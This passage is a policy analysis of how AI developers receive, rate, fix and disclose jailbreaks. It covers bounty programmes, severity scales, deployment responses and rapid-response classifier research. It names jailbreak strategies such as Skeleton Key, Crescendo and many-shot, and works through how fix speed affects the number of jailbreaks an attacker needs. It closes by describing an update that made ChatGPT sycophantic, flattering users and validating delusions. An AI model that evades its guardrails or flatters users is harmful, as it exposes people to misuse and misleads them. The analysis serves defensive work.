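The essay's evidence of missing reporting channels is strong for some companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether the company had acted on his report. The essay goes too far in claiming that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. Anthropic gives them an email address, though it doesn't clearly promise a reply or legal protection.

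The two authors suspect that companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Companies do care about liability. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier models, and later withdrew its support. But this does not show why any particular email went unanswered. An understaffed safety team would explain the silence equally well.

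Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there is good reason to keep a working universal jailbreak secret until it is fixed, since it gives everyone who reads it the abilities that the guardrails were meant to withhold. Some material remains dangerous after the fix, because attackers could adapt the old prompt or try it on another company's model, and weapon instructions that the model has already given are still harmful. This may be why Anthropic is stricter about biology than about cybersecurity, where software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure is a better explanation, because Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the government had intervened, but both explanations could be true.

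Neither explains why a researcher should need permission to say, after a fix, that she found a jailbreak and that the company took six weeks to block it, when this would tell an attacker very little. The NDAs also make it unclear whether she may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The companies take the opposite view of ordinary security flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report a flaw to every AI service it affects. Google describes its approach to rewards as "we buy bugs, not silence", and Google Cloud argues that keeping quiet about repaired flaws leaves them open on other platforms.

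Hidden grading matters because a developer that rates a jailbreak as minor pays less and avoids embarrassment. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. But attackers could use a full public rubric for biology to learn which details of an answer matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing enough for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak counts as severe, and allowing appeals to an independent expert. The expert could see the sensitive parts in confidence, which would address most of the concern about helping attackers.

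### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is a limited embargo, a fixed period in which the researcher stays silent while the developer works on a fix. Embargoes in software security have traditionally lasted a few months. They could often be shorter for hosted AI models, because the developer can update its guardrails for everyone at once without waiting for users to install anything. If the developer cannot fix a jailbreak in time, however, a strict deadline would make a working attack public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reduce this danger by keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret even after the embargo, and letting researchers describe their work only in general terms. Anthropic already coordinates publication in its cyber programme, so extending the practice to biology would mainly require new contract terms.

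Legal protection for good-faith research, often called a safe harbour, would encourage people who now keep quiet to report jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules of its security bounty. But the company decides who has acted in good faith, and the rules put jailbreaks out of scope, so a jailbreaker cannot be sure that the promise applies. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors. A law could bind them, but legislators would have to distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Reasonable tests would be whether a person reported the jailbreak quickly and limited how much harmful material they collected.

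One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a shared clearing house would solve that problem. The precedent is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the US-based Software Engineering Institute that has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It brings the affected companies together to agree on fixes, then publishes an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body to check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade it against a common standard, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. After the embargo, the body would help the finder publish and pay them from a fund that the developers provide.

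This would take grading away from the company with an interest in the result, and a researcher would need to report only once. It would also create a store of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Developers would have to agree to join. Gleave's organisation tests guardrails, so it could gain from a larger market for outside testing. That is a reason to seek other people's views on who should run the body, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

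In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other US universities took a smaller step in the same direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, so it doesn't require a new institution. The tool is at an early stage and cannot make developers respond.

Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. He was speaking about information-sharing in general, but his argument also applies to a clearing house for jailbreaks, because companies that already trust each other can pass on a jailbreak the same day, without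 first negotiating who may see it.

The Forum's agreement does not replace a reporting channel for outsiders. Independent researchers are not party to it, and neither is SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four models FAR.AI tested. Sharing among members also does not address NDAs or grading. Developers could use both channels, with the Forum passing a member's warning to the other five and a clearing house or FLARE-AI taking reports from everyone else.

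Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks it receives, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether open reporting leads to faster fixes than secret bounties do.

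## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A public record of jailbreaks would mean little if every company measured severity in its own way. Companies also need ratings internally, because reports can arrive faster than staff can deal with them. FAR.AI's tests alone produced 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, though many were probably variations on the same idea. A developer with that many has to decide which to fix first, whom to warn, and whether any is serious enough to justify cutting off access to the model until it is fixed.

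If a jailbreak is rated too low, a working attack stays open. If it is rated too high, users may lose access to a model because of something that attackers could have done with a free tool. Ratings also matter when companies warn each other about attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws that its members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about. A company that gets such a warning needs to know whether to respond immediately.

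### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It wanted companies and governments to be able to describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, which is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10.

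The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one, and a team would be right to deal with it before dozens of low reports.

To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

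| Axis | Question for the grader | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Nothing new (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different ones |
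| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The attacker needs skill with language models and does much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (0) | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces exploits impressive to a professional, but works only for someone very good at writing prompts, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model returns 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

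The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a fixed multiple of risk, because adding points then multiplies the risk. A zero for breadth would then leave the risk unchanged. Capability gain needs a different rule, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however easy it is to find. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

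The grader may raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other unresolved ones. The rule prevents a developer from lowering the level after adding up the scores, but the developer can still choose low scores in the first place, and most of the judgment is in choosing them.

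### The moving baseline

Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, became public in December 2021. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the jailbreak provides no capability gain over existing tools.

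Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, which measures the damage an attacker can do to an unpatched machine. The CJS level instead measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do.

Since the grader uses the baseline at the time of assessment, a developer can get a lower rating by waiting. Suppose someone had reported this jailbreak on 1 December 2021, about a week before Log4Shell became public. A developer that graded it that day would have given it a high level. One that graded it in late January would have found many scanners that detected the flaw and could have rated it CJS-0, even though attackers might have used the jailbreak before defenders knew about the flaw. Graders could prevent this by rating a jailbreak against the tools that existed when attackers could first have used it, then rating it again when the baseline changes.

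### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cybersecurity. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), graders give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely attackers are to use it.

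Capability gain influences the rating most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling. A jailbreak that adds little capability cannot rate highly even if it works on everything, and one that adds a great deal cannot rate very low even if it is narrow. Output that scores zero for capability gain can still be harmful. For example, help with flooding a website with traffic could score zero because ready-made tools already do it, but it could still contribute to an attack that takes a hospital's booking system offline.

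Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. She also reports that Microsoft, a Forum member, thinks people should judge incidents by their consequences, such as whether someone got unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. That works for an attack that has already happened, but a developer that receives a report of a new jailbreak usually has to act before there are any consequences to judge, so it needs to estimate what attackers could do.

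### One finding on both scales

Suppose a tester spends two months on a technique that gets a model to write working exploits for one common class of flaw in web applications. The model writes each exploit in an hour, where a specialist would need several days. Someone skilled with language models has to carefully reword the prompt for each new target. The tester reports the technique privately. A grader might score it as follows.

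| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 3 |
| Breadth, or scope | Above 0, since it works on a whole class of flaws | 1 out of 3 |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Low | 1 out of 3 |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 | 0 out of 3 |

On Anthropic's scale, most of the total score comes from capability gain. On the Forum's scale, the jailbreak is moderately severe but unlikely to be used soon. Either result would be a reason to fix the jailbreak promptly but not to cut off access to the model.

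Suppose someone posts the method online. On Anthropic's scale, discoverability goes from zero to the full score, which may raise the jailbreak a level. On the Forum's scale, severity stays the same and likelihood rises. Separating severity from likelihood is more useful to the developer, who can see that the danger rose because of the leak and that the output is no worse than before. If a free tool that writes the same exploits appears a year later, capability gain falls to zero on both scales, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 on Anthropic's.

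These scores are judgments. A grader who thinks a specialist could write each exploit in an afternoon would give a lower score for capability gain, which might lower the severity rating by a level.

### A score with no baseline

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks by how widely they work and how complete their output is. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula

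score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

where *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output of 80% quality. The four terms are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which add up to 0.695, so the score is 6.95 out of 10.

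Most of these quantities are counts, so two people who run the same tests should get nearly the same score. That helps an organisation like 0DIN, which sorts hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*. The score also shows how many companies need a warning.

The score is a poor guide to harm, however. Suppose a technique gives a perfect answer but works on only one subject and only one of 31 models, from one of five vendors. 0DIN sets *R* to zero for a technique that does not carry over to other subjects, so the score is about 3.5. It would be the same whether the subject was making a nerve agent or reproducing the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, which are two of 0DIN's five original test subjects. The 6.95 technique would also score the same whether its output was in every textbook or available nowhere else.

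0DIN applies a crude baseline before scoring a technique. It rejects techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it considers those models too prone to breaking their own rules.

### Hard cases

Several minor jailbreaks can add up to a serious one. Suppose an attacker has a different narrow jailbreak for each of an attack's three steps. Each would score low for breadth, but together they cover the whole attack. Anthropic's rule lets a grader raise the level if the grader knows about all three. It is hard to know about them all when they involve different companies. If attackers split the work between Fable 5.1 and a weaker model, as Trajectory Labs did, a developer that sees only its own part has no reason to raise the level.

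A narrow jailbreak can also be severe because of a single output. A jailbreak that works once, on one program, scores zero for breadth, but if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use, the attacker doesn't need it to work again. Anthropic gives this as a reason to raise the level, and the Forum's floor should have a similar effect. The developer then has to warn the software's makers as well as block the jailbreak, because anyone who already knows about the flaw can still exploit it.

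People can also disagree about the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question, and that question also applies to any rating scale built on capability gain. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools that attackers already have, including "comparable publicly deployed resources." That clearly covers a rival model that anyone can use as it is, but it is less clear whether it covers one that will help only after a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 was so cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests that many attackers could afford to add it to their tools.

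Counting jailbroken rival models in the baseline can remove companies' incentive to fix jailbreaks quickly. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and attackers have a jailbreak for each. Each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero because attackers could use the other model, even though attackers would lose the capability if both companies fixed their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a related point, that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach. The simplest solution is to leave fixable jailbreaks of other hosted models out of the baseline. Open-weight models should stay in, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

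Graders have to measure what a model can do, even if it is open-weight. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. Their employer, Scale AI, has a commercial interest in AI testing, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how readily the models comply. It does not show that the open model is as skilled as the closed ones, because a model may respond to a request for an exploit with one that fails. To set the baseline, graders need to give the open model and the jailbroken one the same task and compare the results.

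Neither cyber scale transfers easily to biology. Anthropic gives its highest capability-gain rating to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, which makes sense in cybersecurity, where novices already have many ready-made tools. In biology, much of the concern is about novices. A jailbreak that corrected a beginner's laboratory mistakes might do little for a trained virologist, and a grader who followed the cyber wording could score it too low. The baseline is also harder to measure. A security team can check within hours whether existing scanners find a flaw, while the Hong trial needed 153 people in a laboratory and still left a wide range of possible effects. 0DIN's score covers chemical and biological weapons, but it avoids this difficulty by leaving out the baseline. A biology scale would need to specify which attackers it covers, and perhaps score novices and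 experts separately.

### Who should do the grading

The developer can rate a jailbreak fastest because it can run its model without guardrails to see what the jailbreak unlocks, and search its logs for signs that anyone has used it. But it has an interest in a low rating. The common standard that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose in their AI Frontiers essay would make it easier to see when a company is being lenient only if the company publishes its score on each axis along with the final level.

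The person who found the jailbreak knows best how hard it was to find, but may earn more if the rating is high. A record of the hours spent and the methods tried would give raters useful evidence for the discoverability score without letting the finder set it.

Governments may know more than companies about what hostile states can already do, which is part of the baseline. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also wants the National Security Agency and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to meet model providers every month. However, a government may rate a jailbreak high or low for unrelated reasons, and can keep its evidence classified.

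Graders will need specialists. Oathout and colleagues recommend that testers agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, score the request separately from the answer, and have cyber experts judge whether what the model built is dangerous. Separate scores help because a request can look alarming and get a useless answer, or look innocent and get a working weapon.

The developer could reasonably give a provisional rating within hours, so that repairs can start. An outside specialist would then regrade any finding rated High or Critical, and any whose finder disputes the rating. Both would record the date and the tools they used as the baseline. Most reports would never reach the specialist, so the extra cost should be modest.

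The Forum could measure how much scores depend on the grader by having staff at two rival developers, a government institute and an independent laboratory score the same 20 old jailbreaks. If they disagreed mostly about capability gain, more detailed rules for the other three scores would help little, and the Forum would do better to publish an agreed list of baseline tools and update it every few months.

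## Fixing a jailbreak and limiting the damage

Once a developer knows how serious a jailbreak is, it has to stop people from using the jailbreak. Some responses take minutes and inconvenience almost nobody, but an attacker can get around them within a day. Others stop the attacker completely but also cut off honest customers. A developer can combine them, starting with a crude measure while its engineers work on a precise fix. The longer the fix takes, the more the crude measure disrupts other users.

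### From blocking an account to suspending the model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts the methods security teams use after a break-in to AI models found to be dangerous after release. It groups a developer's options into five classes: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The table orders the main responses to a jailbreak from mildest to strongest. The time for retraining is Anthropic's published figure, and the other speeds are estimates based on what each step involves.

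| Response | Speed | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the accounts | Minutes | Users banned by mistake | The attacker opens or steals another account |
| Retrain the classifier | Often 1 to 10 days | Users whose harmless requests resemble the attack | Variants may still work |
| Widen the safety margin | Hours | Everyone working near the dangerous subject | A good disguise still gets through |
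| Restrict a feature | Hours to days | Customers whose products rely on the feature | Helps only if the attack needs the feature |
| Route requests to a weaker model | Minutes, if the switch already exists | Users who need the stronger model | Attackers may jailbreak the weaker model too |
| Suspend the model | Hours | Every user | Attackers keep the answers they already have |

Blocking accounts works well against a jailbreak that one person is using in private, because software can do it automatically without other customers noticing. It does very little once someone has posted the method online. People who reach the model through another company's app are harder to identify, so blocking them depends on that company's help.

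Retraining the classifier counters the jailbreak method itself. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that most such fixes take 1 to 10 days, or weeks to months if an attack exposes a basic weakness that needs a new kind of defence. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days. Developers would therefore cut their response time more by detecting jailbreaks sooner and shortening the release process than by speeding up training.

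Widening the safety margin is quicker than retraining the classifier because engineers only have to lower the blocking point. At the earlier example's rate of 150,000 extra refusals a day, each costing users 10 cents, the wider margin would cost $45,000 over the three days engineers spend retraining the classifier. If nobody remembers to change the setting back, it would cost users about $5.5 million over a year.

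Restricting a feature works when the attack depends on that feature. O'Brien and colleagues list several restrictions, including reducing how much text a model can consider at once, ending a session after a set number of prompts and limiting the tools the model may use. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and customers build autonomous agents that the old limit had made impractical. A hostile group then uses such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the attackers and strengthen its monitoring before it can lift the limit.

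Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing them, and a jailbreak that still works exposes only the weaker model's capabilities. Anthropic could do this for Fable 5 at any time because it had built the ability to switch models before launch.

Suspending a model cuts off all its users, including defenders. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it can break customers' products, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, but few people depended on either by then. Anthropic had far more to lose when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, under a US government order that covered only foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it had to suspend access for everyone.

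That case supports the advice of O'Brien and colleagues to prepare before an incident. They want developers to name a decision-maker, set triggers, reserve the right to restrict access in their contracts, and arrange substitutes for customers who cannot do without the model. Approved customers whose accounts are secure can then keep their access while others lose it. In another imagined case, a company also cuts off its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

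For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. None of these responses works for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Learning to block a jailbreak from one example

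Rapid response means detecting a new jailbreak soon after it appears and updating the guardrails to block it and its variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this as an alternative to building an unbreakable guardrail, because other researchers had broken several promising defences within hours of their release. They tested whether a guardrail could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak from a single example.

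The researchers used six known attack strategies. For each, they also prepared a variant that the guardrail would not see beforehand, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old method.

| Strategy | General idea | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second AI model keeps rewriting the request | Disguises sensitive words as well |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside an ordinary task | Uses a different task |
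| Skeleton Key | Persuades the model that its rules have changed | Adds another instruction to comply |
| Many-shot | Shows the model many examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the subject gradually over a conversation | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

The researchers attacked GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a separate classifier screening requests. They gave the defence one successful jailbreak from each strategy. A language model then summarised how the jailbreak worked and wrote imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The defence learned from these imitations and from harmless requests, and the researchers attacked again with requests it had not seen.

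They compared five defences. The first blocked any request that matched a text pattern written by a language model. The second retrained the classifier. The third trained a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth kept the original classifier unchanged but showed it the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a request. The fifth added a one-sentence reminder of the model's principles to each request.

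Retraining the classifier worked best. After training on one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, fewer than 1 in 480 attempts using the same strategies and 1 in 30 using variants would succeed afterwards. The text patterns also cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 15-fold, but their protection weakened much more against variants.

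The imitations accounted for much of the gain. Without them, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over copies and variants, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations lowered the attacks' success rate by roughly another 40%, though the improvement was uneven. A developer can therefore improve protection by using more computing time, without waiting for more real attacks.

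All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. The retrained classifier had the smallest increase, but Peng and colleagues had set its blocking point to keep refusals at their old rate, and they trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that they used for the test. They acknowledge that it may have partly adapted to that collection. Their experiment cannot show whether a chemist or a security tester would face more refusals.

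The models are also old, and the classifier was small. More importantly, Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. In their experiment another AI model judged this, but a real developer may not notice for weeks. The variants were also created before the guardrail changed, so no attacker could study the new version and design a jailbreak against it.

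### What later tests add

Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with attacks written by people. It split by date about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers, then trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This roughly 20-fold drop is close to what Peng and colleagues found for unseen variants, and the evidence is better because real testers chose how to change their methods. But they were attacking the old classifier, so this test doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one either.

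Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a jailbreak detector trained once gradually fails as jailbreaks change. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

A detector that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, because a jailbreak it labels harmless becomes a training example of a harmless request. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, which checks whether a prompt makes models answer requests already known to be harmful, regardless of how the prompt looks. This could supply part of the detection that Peng and colleagues had assumed. The weekly schedule relies on universal jailbreaks changing slowly, which was true in their data but may not remain true as attackers automate the search. The AI Security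 Institute's automated attack of February 2026 shows that the search can be automated.

### How fast a fix has to be

Whether a fix comes soon enough depends on how long the attacker needs the jailbroken model. Suppose a harmful project takes 200 hours of continuous work with the model, and each new jailbreak takes 40 hours to find. If the developer blocks every jailbreak 72 hours after its first use, the attacker needs three, which take 120 hours to find. If the developer blocks them after 24 hours, the attacker needs nine, which take 360 hours. If the developer takes 30 days, one is enough.

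| Time until each jailbreak is blocked | Jailbreaks needed | Searching, at 40 hours each | Searching, at 6 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 40 hours | 6 hours |
| 72 hours | 3 | 120 hours | 18 hours |
| 24 hours | 9 | 360 hours | 54 hours |

If each jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, cutting the window from 30 days to one day raises the attacker's total effort from 240 hours to 560. That would discourage some people, but a determined group could still finish. The example assumes that software uses the model around the clock. Someone who works eight hours a day would get only eight hours of use from each one-day window, and would need 25 jailbreaks and 1,000 hours of searching.

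Forty hours is a realistic search time for a very skilled attacker facing the classifiers of early 2025. Anthropic estimates that the four participants who got past all eight questions in its public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Hundreds of others tried and failed, so the average person would need far longer. The six-hour column comes from the AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. If an attacker can find each new jailbreak that quickly, even fixing each one in a day adds only 54 hours to a 200-hour project.

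The attacker's total search time is roughly the length of the project divided by the exposure window, multiplied by the time each search takes. Halving the window doubles the total, but a tool that lets the attacker search twice as fast cancels the gain. Fixes that block whole families of jailbreaks also make the next one harder to find. If each fix made the next search 25% longer, nine jailbreaks would take about 1,030 hours to find instead of 360.

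Attackers who can find a working jailbreak online don't have to discover one themselves, so what matters for them is how often one is available. In 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At that rate, 200 hours of continuous use would take 42 to 83 days, instead of about eight if one were always available. This was a forecast, and Anthropic did not report how often such jailbreaks had actually been available.

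Anthropic's forecast is comforting only if attackers need the model throughout their project. The company believes that novices building a weapon would, asking dozens of questions over weeks or months. But someone could save up their questions and ask them all on one day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic concedes that a novice might get a full plan in a short time and carry it out without further help, though it thinks sustained advice would be far more useful. The advantage of sustained advice seems plausible for laboratory work, where new problems keep coming up.

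Fixing a jailbreak quickly doesn't help if a single answer is enough to do the harm, as it may be for a hacker who needs one exploit. The attacker needs one jailbreak and one 40-hour search whether the developer responds in an hour or a month. Peng and colleagues make the same point, but hope that people will try a jailbreak on something minor, such as a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. That would warn the developer, but a careful attacker could test the jailbreak on an open-weight model, where the developer wouldn't see it.

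The exposure window also includes the time before anyone notices. An attacker who uses a private jailbreak sparingly might keep it for months. Anthropic considers this unlikely because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online would probably find the same one. That is reasonable if there are few jailbreaks to find, but FAR.AI's building blocks alone can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so two searchers may well find different ones.

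Blocking a jailbreak doesn't take back the answers it has already produced, so the developer also needs to search its logs for earlier uses, which is possible only if it kept them. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers eligible business customers zero data retention until it finishes building storage that the customers control themselves. If one of these customers, or someone with a customer's stolen password, used a jailbreak in the meantime, Anthropic might have no record to search.

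### How fixes fail

A fix may block the reported prompt but miss its variants. After retraining Fable 5's classifier in June 2026, Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% for the technique Amazon's researchers had found, but that figure covers only that technique. Red-teamers can check for this failure by reworking the jailbreak as soon as the fix is live and counting how often the new versions succeed. Logs may also help, since an account that is blocked several times and then continues for hours without another block may have found a version that works, or may have stopped trying.

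Fixing a jailbreak can also block harmless users. When Anthropic tested rapid response on human attacks, its new classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. To notice a change like this, the developer needs to measure refusals separately for each subject and read complaints from people who work in it. Anthropic thinks adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably solve the problem.

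Developers are slower to remove such blocks than to impose them. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's block on biology questions, and what it describes as a 60% cut in wrongly blocked cybersecurity requests came later, with Fable 5.1. Both delays may have been reasonable, because loosening a guardrail by mistake can do more damage than leaving it too strict for a month. But an emergency measure should have a review date, because honest users who are wrongly blocked may leave instead of complaining.

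A new fix can also make old jailbreaks work again. A classifier trained heavily on this month's attacks may become worse at recognising last year's, and raising the blocking threshold to reduce wrong refusals may let old jailbreaks through. Developers can't learn this from reports of new jailbreaks, so they have to keep a library of old ones and test every update against all of them. Before it introduced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic replayed jailbreaks that had worked against an early version of its classifiers. The new version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

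Some evidence suggests that frequent updates need not cause forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduced a classifier designed to learn from unfamiliar jailbreaks as they appear, and the researchers tested after each update how well it still judged familiar prompts. After the final update, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 85% to 86% for every type of attack. However, the researchers restarted from the original classifier for each wave of attacks. They did not measure what happens when a developer adds one fix on top of another for a year, which is when old vulnerabilities would be most likely to return.

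Finally, a developer may announce a fix that nobody has checked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that the Institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the system available for testing. The fix may have worked, but outsiders had no way of knowing. A drop in jailbreak reports would not have shown that it worked, because reports also drop when people stop looking or keep their findings to themselves.

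Large developers sell the same model through their own websites, programming interfaces and other companies' clouds, so a fix that passes laboratory tests may not reach all of them. Anthropic says it regularly tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across its products. It also treats any period when its classifiers are down and harmful requests get answers as worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation.

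The easiest way to check a fix is to ask whoever found the jailbreak to retry it, along with a few variants, on the product customers use. The developer could pay for this as part of the bounty. For the most serious jailbreaks, the developer should also give the final version to an independent tester. Anthropic has promised to share with the US government the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so that others can test them.

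## Catching harms that need no jailbreak

A developer could block every reported jailbreak and still sell a harmful product, because a model can cause harm while working as released. Red-teamers and bounty hunters look for ways past the guardrails, so they are unlikely to report harms the guardrails don't cover. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. A worse case followed that winter, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI), to create sexual images of real people, including children.

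### An update that flattered its users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

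During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

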